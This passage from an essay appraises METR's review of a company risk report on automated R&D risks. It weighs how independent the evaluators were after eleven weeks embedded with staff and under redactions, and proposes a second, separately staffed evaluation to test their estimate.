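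A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence. The evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. After eleven weeks among Anthropic's staff, METR was evidently still willing to contradict them in public. However, "plausible" is a mild word, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the evidence supported a stronger one.

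Eleven weeks is also short compared with the years that auditors spend with a client, so the assessment tested the contract more than the evaluators' resistance to slow drift. A stronger test would give the unredacted evidence to a second organisation, with staff who had never worked at Anthropic, and ask for its own estimate before it saw METR's. The same confidentiality terms would bind the second team, so competitors would learn nothing more. If the two estimates were close, readers would have a better reason to trust them than METR's word alone.
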